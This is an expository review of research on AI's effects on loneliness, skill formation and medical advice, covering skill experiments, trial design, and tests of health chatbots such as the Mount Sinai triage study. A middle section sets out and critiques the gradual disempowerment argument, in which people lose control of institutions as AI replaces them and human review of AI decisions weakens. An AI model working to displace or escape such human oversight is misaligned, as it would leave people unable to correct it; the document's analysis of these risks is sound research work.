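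In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, an observational study, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict later connection. The study left the direction of cause unclear, a problem that experiments can solve in a month.

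Longer trials also need more people, because starting scores predict final scores less well over several years. If the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.5, a trial would need about 1,180 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1. If half the participants dropped out, it would have to recruit nearly 2,400 per group.

It would be cheaper to survey the participants in a month-long trial again. The French participants began their daily conversations in January 2026. If the researchers contacted both groups in 2028 and found that the people they had asked to talk to AI still did so more often, the random assignment would have created a difference in use that lasted two years. They could then compare the groups' loneliness without worrying that lonely people had chosen the chatbot. If both groups were using AI equally often by then, the survey could show only whether the month of conversations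 had a lasting effect.

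## Effects on skills and judgement, in one person and across a society

Researchers can ask people whether they feel lonely, but they have to test people's skills, and the result depends on when they give the test and whether people can use the chatbot during it.

### With the tool, without it, and years later

In a hypothetical example, two trainee accountants start in the same week. Tom gets 90% of his tax returns right with a chatbot's help, while Ana gets 70% right without one. When the chatbot is down one morning, Tom gets only 60% right. Three years later, he might be well behind Ana because he never learned the rules, or ahead of her because the chatbot let him take on harder clients sooner.

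A study of one of these outcomes doesn't establish the others. Tom may have learned nothing despite his 90%, and the damage may be smaller than his 60% suggests, since a week of practice might bring him up to Ana's level. His employer may care most about the 90% if it expects to always have the tool. But the firm needs someone who can notice when the chatbot gets a return wrong, and whether it will have such a person in fifteen years depends on what its trainees are learning now.

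*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current research misses this last outcome. Experiments can measure whether people are acquiring a skill, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover millions of people, but mostly show them using skills they already have.

### Tests on the same day

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

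The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the total, though the paper gives 17%. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about one to seven points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit probably hid some of the AI group's speed advantage.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group without AI learned more. If they are right, AI users get less practice at finding errors, the skill they most need for checking AI-written code.

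How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Seven people asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to check and repair their work, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest, at 24%. These programmers chose their own approach, and the more capable ones may have preferred to write the code themselves, so asking only about concepts may not be what raised their scores. Researchers could settle this with an experiment in which they tell half the AI users to ask only for explanations.

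In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people to test how they perform after losing AI help. In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some were given a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

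Much of that gap may come from a flaw that the researchers noticed themselves. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could still solve three with the assistant's help. The analysis therefore kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the other group. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone before the AI became available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a smaller third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points and the AI group skipped more questions.

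Liu and colleagues also found that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for answers. In the second trial, they solved 65% of the final problems, 12 points fewer than the comparison group. But people who had the assistant and said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group. The assistant can hardly have caused that lead, so it probably reflects differences between the people who chose not to use it and everyone else. Such differences could also partly explain the deficit among those who asked for answers.

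The six-point gap is more trustworthy because it compares the groups as the researchers assigned them. Still, people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, and the gap could have other causes. The comparison group had just practised on 11 problems, while the AI group had done less of the work themselves. Pay didn't depend on right answers, so people annoyed at losing the AI had little reason to try hard. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They could find out cheaply by testing the same people again the next day.

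### Better answers from 1,053 students

Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI tested how well students perform while using ChatGPT (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*). They gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to recommend ways for the university's shop to reach more alumni. Whole classes were randomly assigned to get ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training taught students to explain why an idea should work and when it would fail.

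Graders scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. ChatGPT raised the average by 0.86, from about 2.1 to about 3.0, and brought the answers closer to those of three experts. The training didn't raise scores, but it changed how students reasoned. Students who also had ChatGPT still used what they had just learned, which is good news about judgement, at least within the hour.

The result is weak evidence of what ChatGPT taught the students, because the researchers never tested them without it. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". The paper is more careful. About half the improvement came from the substance of the recommendations and not just the writing, but the researchers "cannot say" whether students learned that substance or merely got it from ChatGPT. Giving all the students a second case a month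 later, without a chatbot, would have helped to answer this.

OpenAI has also tested ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions and exercises. According to *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), more than 300 college students prepared for two exams using either study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students who used study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. Exams measure learning better than coursework done with the tool. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether study mode teaches better than the version most students use.

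### Months and years

In the largest school study under way, the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are following nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia over several months. The students have a version of ChatGPT designed to lead them to an answer instead of giving it. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the app first asks what the essay is for. The researchers combine students' chat records with standardised tests and also track motivation and persistence. They expected findings by the end of 2026, and OpenAI (2026) has committed to publishing them.

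OpenAI developed a set of measures for this work, some of which use programs to grade the quality of students' conversations with the app. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a commentary from Durham University, expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable for the conversation grades, which also can't be used to compare users with non-users, since non-users have no conversations to grade. The set also includes established tests of critical thinking and memory, and schools can add exam results. The test and exam results should carry the most weight.

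Low use may make any effect hard to see. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. These weekly users made up fewer than one in five of all the students. If the app raised their test scores by five points and did nothing for anyone else, the average for all students would rise by less than one point.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025 and looks for patterns in their practice that suggest AI use. Among most users, stronger patterns went with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users who appeared on the rosters of two major competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards the patterns went with better results without AI. The researchers suggest that competitions which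 ban AI select people who use it to practise more, rather than those who use it to avoid practice. The data also fits a simpler explanation, that talented people improve whatever they do.

### Doctors after AI support

Some of the most direct evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI is not a chatbot but a tool that highlights suspicious growths on a screen, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

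The share of examined patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% interval 16 to 105). If the decline is real, it is far more serious than a low quiz score.

But the researchers didn't randomise anything, so patients may have differed between the two periods. If the centres began to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, doctors would find fewer in the examinations without AI, even if they were as skilled as before. A better test would have all doctors work without AI on some randomly chosen days each month for a year or two.

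Beginners may also respond differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The program may point out growths that beginners would have missed, while experts who rely on it may come to search less carefully. The study had only six doctors, though, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

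### The gradual disempowerment argument

A chatbot can improve one student's answer and still make a class worse off, for example if everyone hands in the same idea. Asirvatham and colleagues found that ChatGPT left the variety of marketing ideas across students largely unchanged, though some earlier experiments had found that AI narrowed the variety of ideas. Their study lasted two days, but other effects on groups could take decades and concern much more than marketing.

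*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. Anthropic's disempowerment study looked for harm in single conversations, but this argument would hold even if every conversation went well.

The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by their taxes. One objection is that societies look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote, and most have working relatives who care what happens to them, so it is hard to know how well they would fare if nobody's work were needed.

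The next premise is that AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles, and that competition will push institutions to use it. For example, an office that decides disability benefit claims might have an AI draft each decision. If the draft is nearly always right and accepting it saves an official forty minutes, then any official who starts from scratch falls behind and claimants wait longer, so it is sensible to accept the draft every time.

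*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because claimants may protest, courts may require a human decision, and voters may elect a government that slows the change. A gradual change also gives people more time to react than a sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues might reply that people react best to a clear event, and that accepting any one draft doesn't look like one.

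The next step in the argument is that institutions will respond less to people as they need people less. After ten years, the benefits office may employ a third as many officials, and none of them may know how to decide a difficult claim unaided. They could still legally overrule the AI, but they would have no independent basis for doing so. Critics can answer that AI may strengthen ordinary people too. A claimant with an excellent AI lawyer has more influence over the office than one with no lawyer, and the people who own AI companies would still have power. Both points make it more likely that some people keep control, but a claimant's AI lawyer doesn't help much if the office can afford a better one, and rule by a few owners would still leave most people disempowered.

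Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, culture and government influence one another, so a loss in one can spread to the others. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could pay for lobbying against limits on it, and voters might learn about the dispute from the companies' own chatbots. But institutions can also correct one another, as when courts overrule ministers or newspapers expose a company. The argument holds only if the spread of losses is stronger than this correction, and nobody has measured either well enough to know whether it is.

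The last step, from lost influence to an existential catastrophe, is the hardest to accept. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from viable jobs, and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Mass poverty would be visible long before the end of that chain, and governments could tax AI companies to provide people with incomes. The outcome would depend on whether people still had the power to make governments do so.

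Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as evidence for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, but the connection is weaker than that suggests. People who lose their skill at fractions can still vote, and highly skilled workers have little leverage if nobody needs to hire them. Skill matters more when a society wants to take back decisions it has handed to AI. A benefits office can't easily do this if it last trained an official ten years ago.

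### Why the comparison group changes too

Ordinary trials rely on the assumption that giving a chatbot to one person doesn't affect anyone in the comparison group, which is false for many social effects.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and employers offer 200 interviews. Researchers give half the applicants a chatbot that writes better letters.

| Who has the chatbot | Chance of an interview with it | Chance without it |
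|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20% |
| Half the applicants | 25% | 15% |
| Everyone | 20% | – |

The trial finds a benefit of ten percentage points because users gained five points and non-users lost five, but giving the chatbot to everyone would benefit nobody.

A trial can also miss a harm entirely. If employers use AI to do junior work and cut the number of interviews to 120, the average applicant's chance of getting one falls to 12%. The cut hurts applicants both with and without the chatbot, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal it. A trial would miss gradual disempowerment for the same reason, because people who never use AI would still live under the same government as those who do.

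According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the Polish researchers questioned whether earlier trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI had exaggerated its benefits. The trials may have done so if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. For example, AI might raise detection from 28% to 30%, while the same doctors slip to 24% on the patients they examine without it. The trial would then report a gain of six points when the true gain was two.

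Comparison groups may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In an early pilot for Anthropic's programming experiment, 35% of people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. These measures work in an hour-long study of 52 people, but not in a study of a whole region over several years.

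### Designs that could measure wider effects

Researchers can randomise whole schools, companies or towns instead of individuals. If students in a school with AI change how their classmates study, or teachers respond by setting harder work, the school's average includes those effects. The Bocconi trial used this approach on a small scale by randomising classes.

This needs many more people, because students in one school resemble one another. Researchers estimate the cost with this formula:

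design effect = 1 + (people per group − 1) × similarity within groups

Estonia has about 20,000 students in 154 schools, or 130 per school. If 15% of the variation in test scores lies between schools, the design effect is 1 + 129 × 0.15, or about 20. In a trial that randomised schools, 20,000 students would therefore provide about as much information as 1,000 students randomised individually. Adding schools would help far more than adding students at the same schools.

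Few governments would permanently deny a popular tool to half their schools, but most can't introduce it everywhere at once. They can stagger the introduction, using a lottery to decide which schools start this year and which start later. Suppose that average scores on a test taken without AI fall from 60 to 59 in the early schools and rise from 60 to 62 in those still waiting. The estimated effect is a loss of three points, whereas researchers who looked only at the early schools would have found a loss of one.

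The same lottery could work for bank branches or a country's benefit offices. Once everyone has joined, there is no comparison group left, so a lottery with a maximum wait of two years can measure little beyond two years of effects. Schools that know they are next may also start preparing early.

Estonia has introduced its programme in stages, but it didn't assign schools to those stages at random. All 154 upper secondary schools were included in the first year, and the plan was for vocational schools to follow in September 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia*. Vocational students differ from the others in many ways, so researchers would have to compare changes in scores instead of the scores themselves, and assume that the two kinds of school would otherwise have changed in parallel. Students waiting for the programme also use AI. Between 64% and 90%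 of Estonian students were already using commercial tools before it began, and its director, Ivo Visak, says in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that even pupils in basic schools use AI on a massive scale. A staggered introduction there would measure the effect of guided AI use compared with unguided use, which is useful for a minister but doesn't show how AI itself affects learning.

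Researchers can measure effects on non-users directly by varying the share of people in each place who get the tool. They might offer the letter-writing chatbot to 20% of jobseekers in some towns and 80% in others, choosing both the towns and the people at random. If jobseekers without the chatbot get fewer interviews in the 80% towns than in the 20% towns, the users' gains come partly at their expense. The towns need to be far enough apart that their residents don't compete for the same jobs.

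All these designs also need a measure of human control. In the benefits office, researchers could take old claims with known correct decisions, insert a mistake into some of the AI's drafts, and count how many the officials catch. They could repeat this test every year in offices randomly assigned to start using AI at different times. If officials in the early offices caught 80% of the mistakes in the first year and 40% in the fifth, while those in offices still waiting for AI stayed near 80%, human approval would have become a much weaker safeguard, even if the AI's ordinary decisions had improved.

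Changes in national law or a shared culture affect every town, so researchers have no unaffected town to use as a comparison. They can track trends, such as how many trainees each profession takes on and how often officials overrule an AI, but they won't be able to cleanly separate AI's influence from everything else that changed in the same years.

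## Testing chatbots that give medical advice

Doctors can often tell whether medical advice is right, so researchers have more ways to test it than to test for loneliness or lost skills. In the quickest tests, a program scores a model's answers against a checklist. The slowest tests take place in working clinics, and researchers have run very few of them.

### Answers scored against a checklist

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a model has to write the next reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, which lists criteria and the number of points each is worth. A second model checks which criteria the reply meets and adds up the points.

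Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her two-month-old son has a temperature of 38.5°C. The rubric might give 10 points for telling her to get him to a doctor at once, 4 for asking how he is feeding and 3 for plain language. It might subtract 9 for suggesting aspirin. A clear reply that tells her to get him to a doctor at once but doesn't ask about feeding earns 13 of the 17 available points, or 76%. If the reply also recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol, it still scores 76%, because the rubric has no criterion about the dose.

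In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found that grading with rubrics often misses medical errors. They planted a single error in each of a set of answers and scored each answer before and after. On HealthBench and two similar tests, the score often stayed the same, in one case even though the planted error made the dose a hundred times too high. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of the planted errors, and in about 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when they included an instruction to check a particular fact, but to write one, a physician has to guess in advance what the model will get wrong.

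Physicians also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30% for criteria about asking for missing information, both of which matter a lot to someone deciding whether to go to hospital. The grading model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, so a better grader wouldn't remove the disagreement.

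A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on it, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). The physicians' score doesn't mean most of their advice was wrong, because a rubric lists everything its writers hoped to see, and a doctor may leave out half of that if the colleague asking already knows it. OpenAI also wrote the test, and its own product came first, although about a third of the cases came from physicians trying to make models fail, which should have lowered the models' scores.

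### How often following the advice could do severe harm

A chatbot can score well on average and still give a few dangerous replies. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) therefore built a benchmark that counts potential harm. They took real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, changed details so that nobody could identify the patients, and kept 100 cases across ten specialties. They then listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated how much good or harm each would do. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it severe.

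Responses from 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried the same potential in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice, and the best tool reduced the rate by more than 90%.

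More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the model left out something the patient needed. Some of these were graded strictly, because the grading program often counts a step as missing if the reply implies it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The 24.6% rate therefore describes what could happen if a doctor did exactly what the reply listed and nothing more. Most doctors would fill in some of the gaps. A patient often couldn't, but patients also don't write like the doctors in these cases, who supply an organised history and know which details matter.

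### Doctors reading answers to patients' questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos and colleagues (2026) had physicians read four chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask, 888 answers in all. The physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites this range as a reason to test for harm as well as accuracy.

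Physicians reading without a rubric can notice errors that a rubric omits, so they would probably catch the paracetamol dose. They still can't see what the patient does next. A worried father may ignore a dangerous suggestion because he has already called the doctor, or he may read only the paragraph that contains it. It would also be wrong to apply the 5% figure to the 300 million people who, according to OpenAI, bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. The 222 questions all asked for advice, but many of those people want help understanding a lab result or preparing for an appointment.

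OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a more favorable comparison. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, without AI but with as much time as they liked, and a separate panel rated these against answers from several models, 3,500 in all. The panel preferred the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users got from May, to the physicians' answers, and found that they missed fewer warning signs. This result and the less favorable one could both be true of the same chatbot, since a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer one time in twenty may still do better than a doctor who has to reply in writing to a stranger. In a surgery, the doctor could ask questions and examine the patient.

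OpenAI also monitors real conversations for factual errors, and says the share of health replies with at least one suspected error fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how many errors remain. A reply can be free of factual errors and still give bad advice, as ChatGPT Health did with a patient having an asthma attack.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

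OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a limited group of users on 7 January 2026, at first as a separate space within ChatGPT. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing it with short written patient cases, called vignettes.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the program on 60 vignettes, each sent as a message from a patient. The program had to choose one of four recommendations: (A) monitor the problem at home, (B) see a doctor in the next few weeks, (C) see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or (D) go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already agreed on the right answer, or on two acceptable ones, for each vignette. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting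 care.

News outlets reported the paper's finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. The paper's supplement shows which emergencies these were.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results in the message | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
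| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% is 33 of the 64 answers in the first two rows. (In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.) The researchers chose those two emergencies because the danger was still developing, and they reported the four textbook emergencies separately. Across all six, the program under-triaged 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies, because the researchers didn't choose the six to match the emergencies people bring to it.

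The asthma patient is probably the "suffocating woman" of the news reports. The vignette describes a 36-year-old, a man in half the versions, who has been wheezing for twelve hours despite using an inhaler four times but can still speak in full sentences. The test results include slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, a sign of impending respiratory failure, so the researchers had good reason to call this an emergency. But a patient at home would rarely know their carbon dioxide level. The version without test results omits this strongest clue, but the only accepted answer is still D.

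ChatGPT Health often described the danger correctly and then advised waiting. In several answers it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to go to hospital. Most of such an answer would pass a fact-check.

At the other extreme, the program was too cautious in 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home. The figure was 34% when the message included test results and 95% when it didn't. Healthcare Brew notes that the program never sent these patients to the emergency department and mostly suggested things like a doctor's appointment. It told one of them, a young adult with rectal bleeding, to see a doctor in 31 of 32 answers. A doctor who couldn't examine the patient might well have done the same.

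The researchers also tested whether people who mentioned suicidal thoughts saw a banner with a crisis line's number. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The supplement's figures look more erratic than inverted. The banner appeared in 17% of answers to people who had a method in mind, 24% to people with active thoughts but no method, and 6% to a person with only passive thoughts. For one person with a method in mind, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and history, but never when the message also contained test results.

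### Why 960 answers are not 960 cases

The study's 960 answers come from 60 vignettes, each written in 16 versions. All 16 versions describe the same illness, and the program tends to answer them alike, so they provide less evidence than answers to 960 different cases would. For example, the program got all 16 versions of the diabetic ketoacidosis vignette without test results right. This shows that it can handle one case reliably, which is much weaker evidence of its ability than 16 correct answers to different cases.

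The design effect, used earlier for students in the same school, works for versions of the same vignette too. If the answers within a vignette have a correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.5 = 8.5

960 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 113

The 960 answers then carry about as much information as one answer to each of 113 unrelated cases. This number depends on the correlation, which researchers should estimate from their own data.

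| Correlation within a vignette | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 960 |
| 0.2 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 113 |
| 0.8 | 74 |
| 1 | 60 |

Even an effective sample size of 113 is probably too high, because the 60 vignettes are 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and once without. If all 32 answers to a scenario have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the effective sample size falls to about 58.

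The correction matters most for the emergencies. Treating the 64 answers as independent gives a 95% interval for the under-triage rate of about 39% to 64%. If their correlation is 0.5, they carry only as much information as seven or eight independent answers, and the interval widens to roughly 16% to 87%. The correlation calculated from these answers is about 0.6, so the true uncertainty is a little greater. The correction also can't make up for having only two illnesses. If the researchers had happened to pick a different developing emergency instead of asthma, the under-triage rate might have been 10% or 90%.

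The 16 versions were still worth running because they allow a fair comparison of the same illness under different conditions. When someone played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3% to 13%. Of the eight effects the researchers had planned to test, only this one was statistically significant. They found no significant difference by race, but the interval for under-triage ran from half the odds to more than seven times the odds for Black patients, so the test could have missed a serious bias.

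NOHARM has the same structure. Its 1,000 variants of 100 cases showed that models do worse when irrelevant details change, but the variants didn't add any new patients to the original 100.

### Criticism and a retest

OpenAI welcomed independent research, according to Pulse Today, but told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real situations. The researchers had told the program to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. They had already argued in the paper that it was unlikely to perform better with real patients, who give messier information than the vignettes did. That would follow if the program couldn't ask for more information, but a chatbot that can ask questions might recover some of what the patient left out.

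Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested this criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. The table shows the under-triage rate on the same four emergency vignettes, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis.

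| Wording of the message | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | one of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | one letter only | 21% |

Free text made the score worse in this experiment, although critics of the Mount Sinai study would have expected it to help. It had helped in an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which used a different asthma case. In that experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' failures, but withdrew that claim after the second experiment.

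Much of the 50% comes from converting free-text answers into letters. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically wrote that the patient should check their glucose and ketones, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two of the six models also judged all the free-text answers, and they scored this as C. But the scale has no option between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and a sensible answer can fall between the two. Future tests could easily add a fifth letter for "today".

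The retest doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. It used other models, and in every format they usually rated the asthma patient without test results as less urgent than D. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought C was appropriate for that patient, so the dispute is partly about what the right medical advice is. Most of the 33 under-triaged answers in the original study were about asthma, so its result depends heavily on the correct label for this patient. A panel of emergency doctors who hadn't seen any model's answers could settle that.

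The size of a triage error matters as well as its frequency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two triage systems on 10,030 cases using a five-level scale of urgency. Among the most urgent cases, one system rated 67% too low and the other 85%. When the first system made this error, it was nearly always off by a single level, while the second put 45% of these patients at least two levels too low. A patient placed in the second-highest level will still get urgent attention, so the second system is far more dangerous than the overall error rates suggest.

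Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

ChatGPT Health has also changed since January. The study log records a version of GPT-5 mini, but the product OpenAI launched across the United States in July runs on newer, stronger models. OpenAI no longer confines ChatGPT Health to a separate space, because people in the early test had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions, and testing ordinary ChatGPT as well would be useful.

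### When people use the chatbot

In all these tests, somebody has already decided what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Oxford, let members of the public decide. According to Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the team gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios (ten in all) and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use, typically a search engine.

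| | Chatbots given the full scenario | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 95% | 34% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56% | 44% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Many chatbot users left out details the chatbot needed, and small changes in wording often produced very different advice.

The second row matters more for safety than the drop from 95% to 34%, because someone with a burst appendix needs to get to hospital but doesn't need to know the name of the condition. On that measure, the chatbots were right only 56% of the time even when they had all the facts. Their own judgement therefore accounts for 44 points of the shortfall from a perfect score, and bad communication accounts for another 12.

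The participants weren't ill. A person with real chest pain can answer questions about it that a volunteer reading a scenario can't, and is likely to try harder. Real patients may also be too frightened to type much, or may want to hear that nothing is wrong. The models were also older ones, including GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for missing context. Repeating the experiment with it would show whether that helps the public.

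Doctors also fail to use some of the good advice a chatbot gives them. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, some with AI and some without. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out the chatbot's good suggestions, and they still scored below several AI systems working alone. When they used the chatbot, they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the chatbot.

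In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* with results that look very different. Microsoft AI describes the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

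This was a harder test of diagnosis than a vignette, because the AI had to work out what to ask. But a simulated patient answers each question clearly and never forgets a symptom or declines a blood test. When Bean and colleagues had ordinary people supply the information, most of the diagnostic skill disappeared. Both studies could be right about the same model, and someone could test this by giving Microsoft's system to the Oxford volunteers.

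### In the clinic

One of the few large studies with real patients took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. It runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record and warns them if something looks wrong. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

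This is much better evidence than a benchmark score because it comes from busy clinicians treating ill patients. But the physicians judged the clinicians' written records, and a warning about a missing detail may lead a clinician to improve the record more than the care. When the clinics followed up with patients, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a benefit to the few who were seriously ill would be hard to detect this way.

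The results also can't be applied to someone using ChatGPT at home. At Penda a trained person examined the patient, decided what to enter and could reject the AI's suggestion. Researchers have begun to study patients using a chatbot themselves. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested this in a primary care clinic, but a feasibility study mainly shows whether a larger trial would be practical. Patients in any clinic have also already decided to seek care, the decision a chatbot at home is most likely to change.

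### Delayed care, needless visits and health after a year

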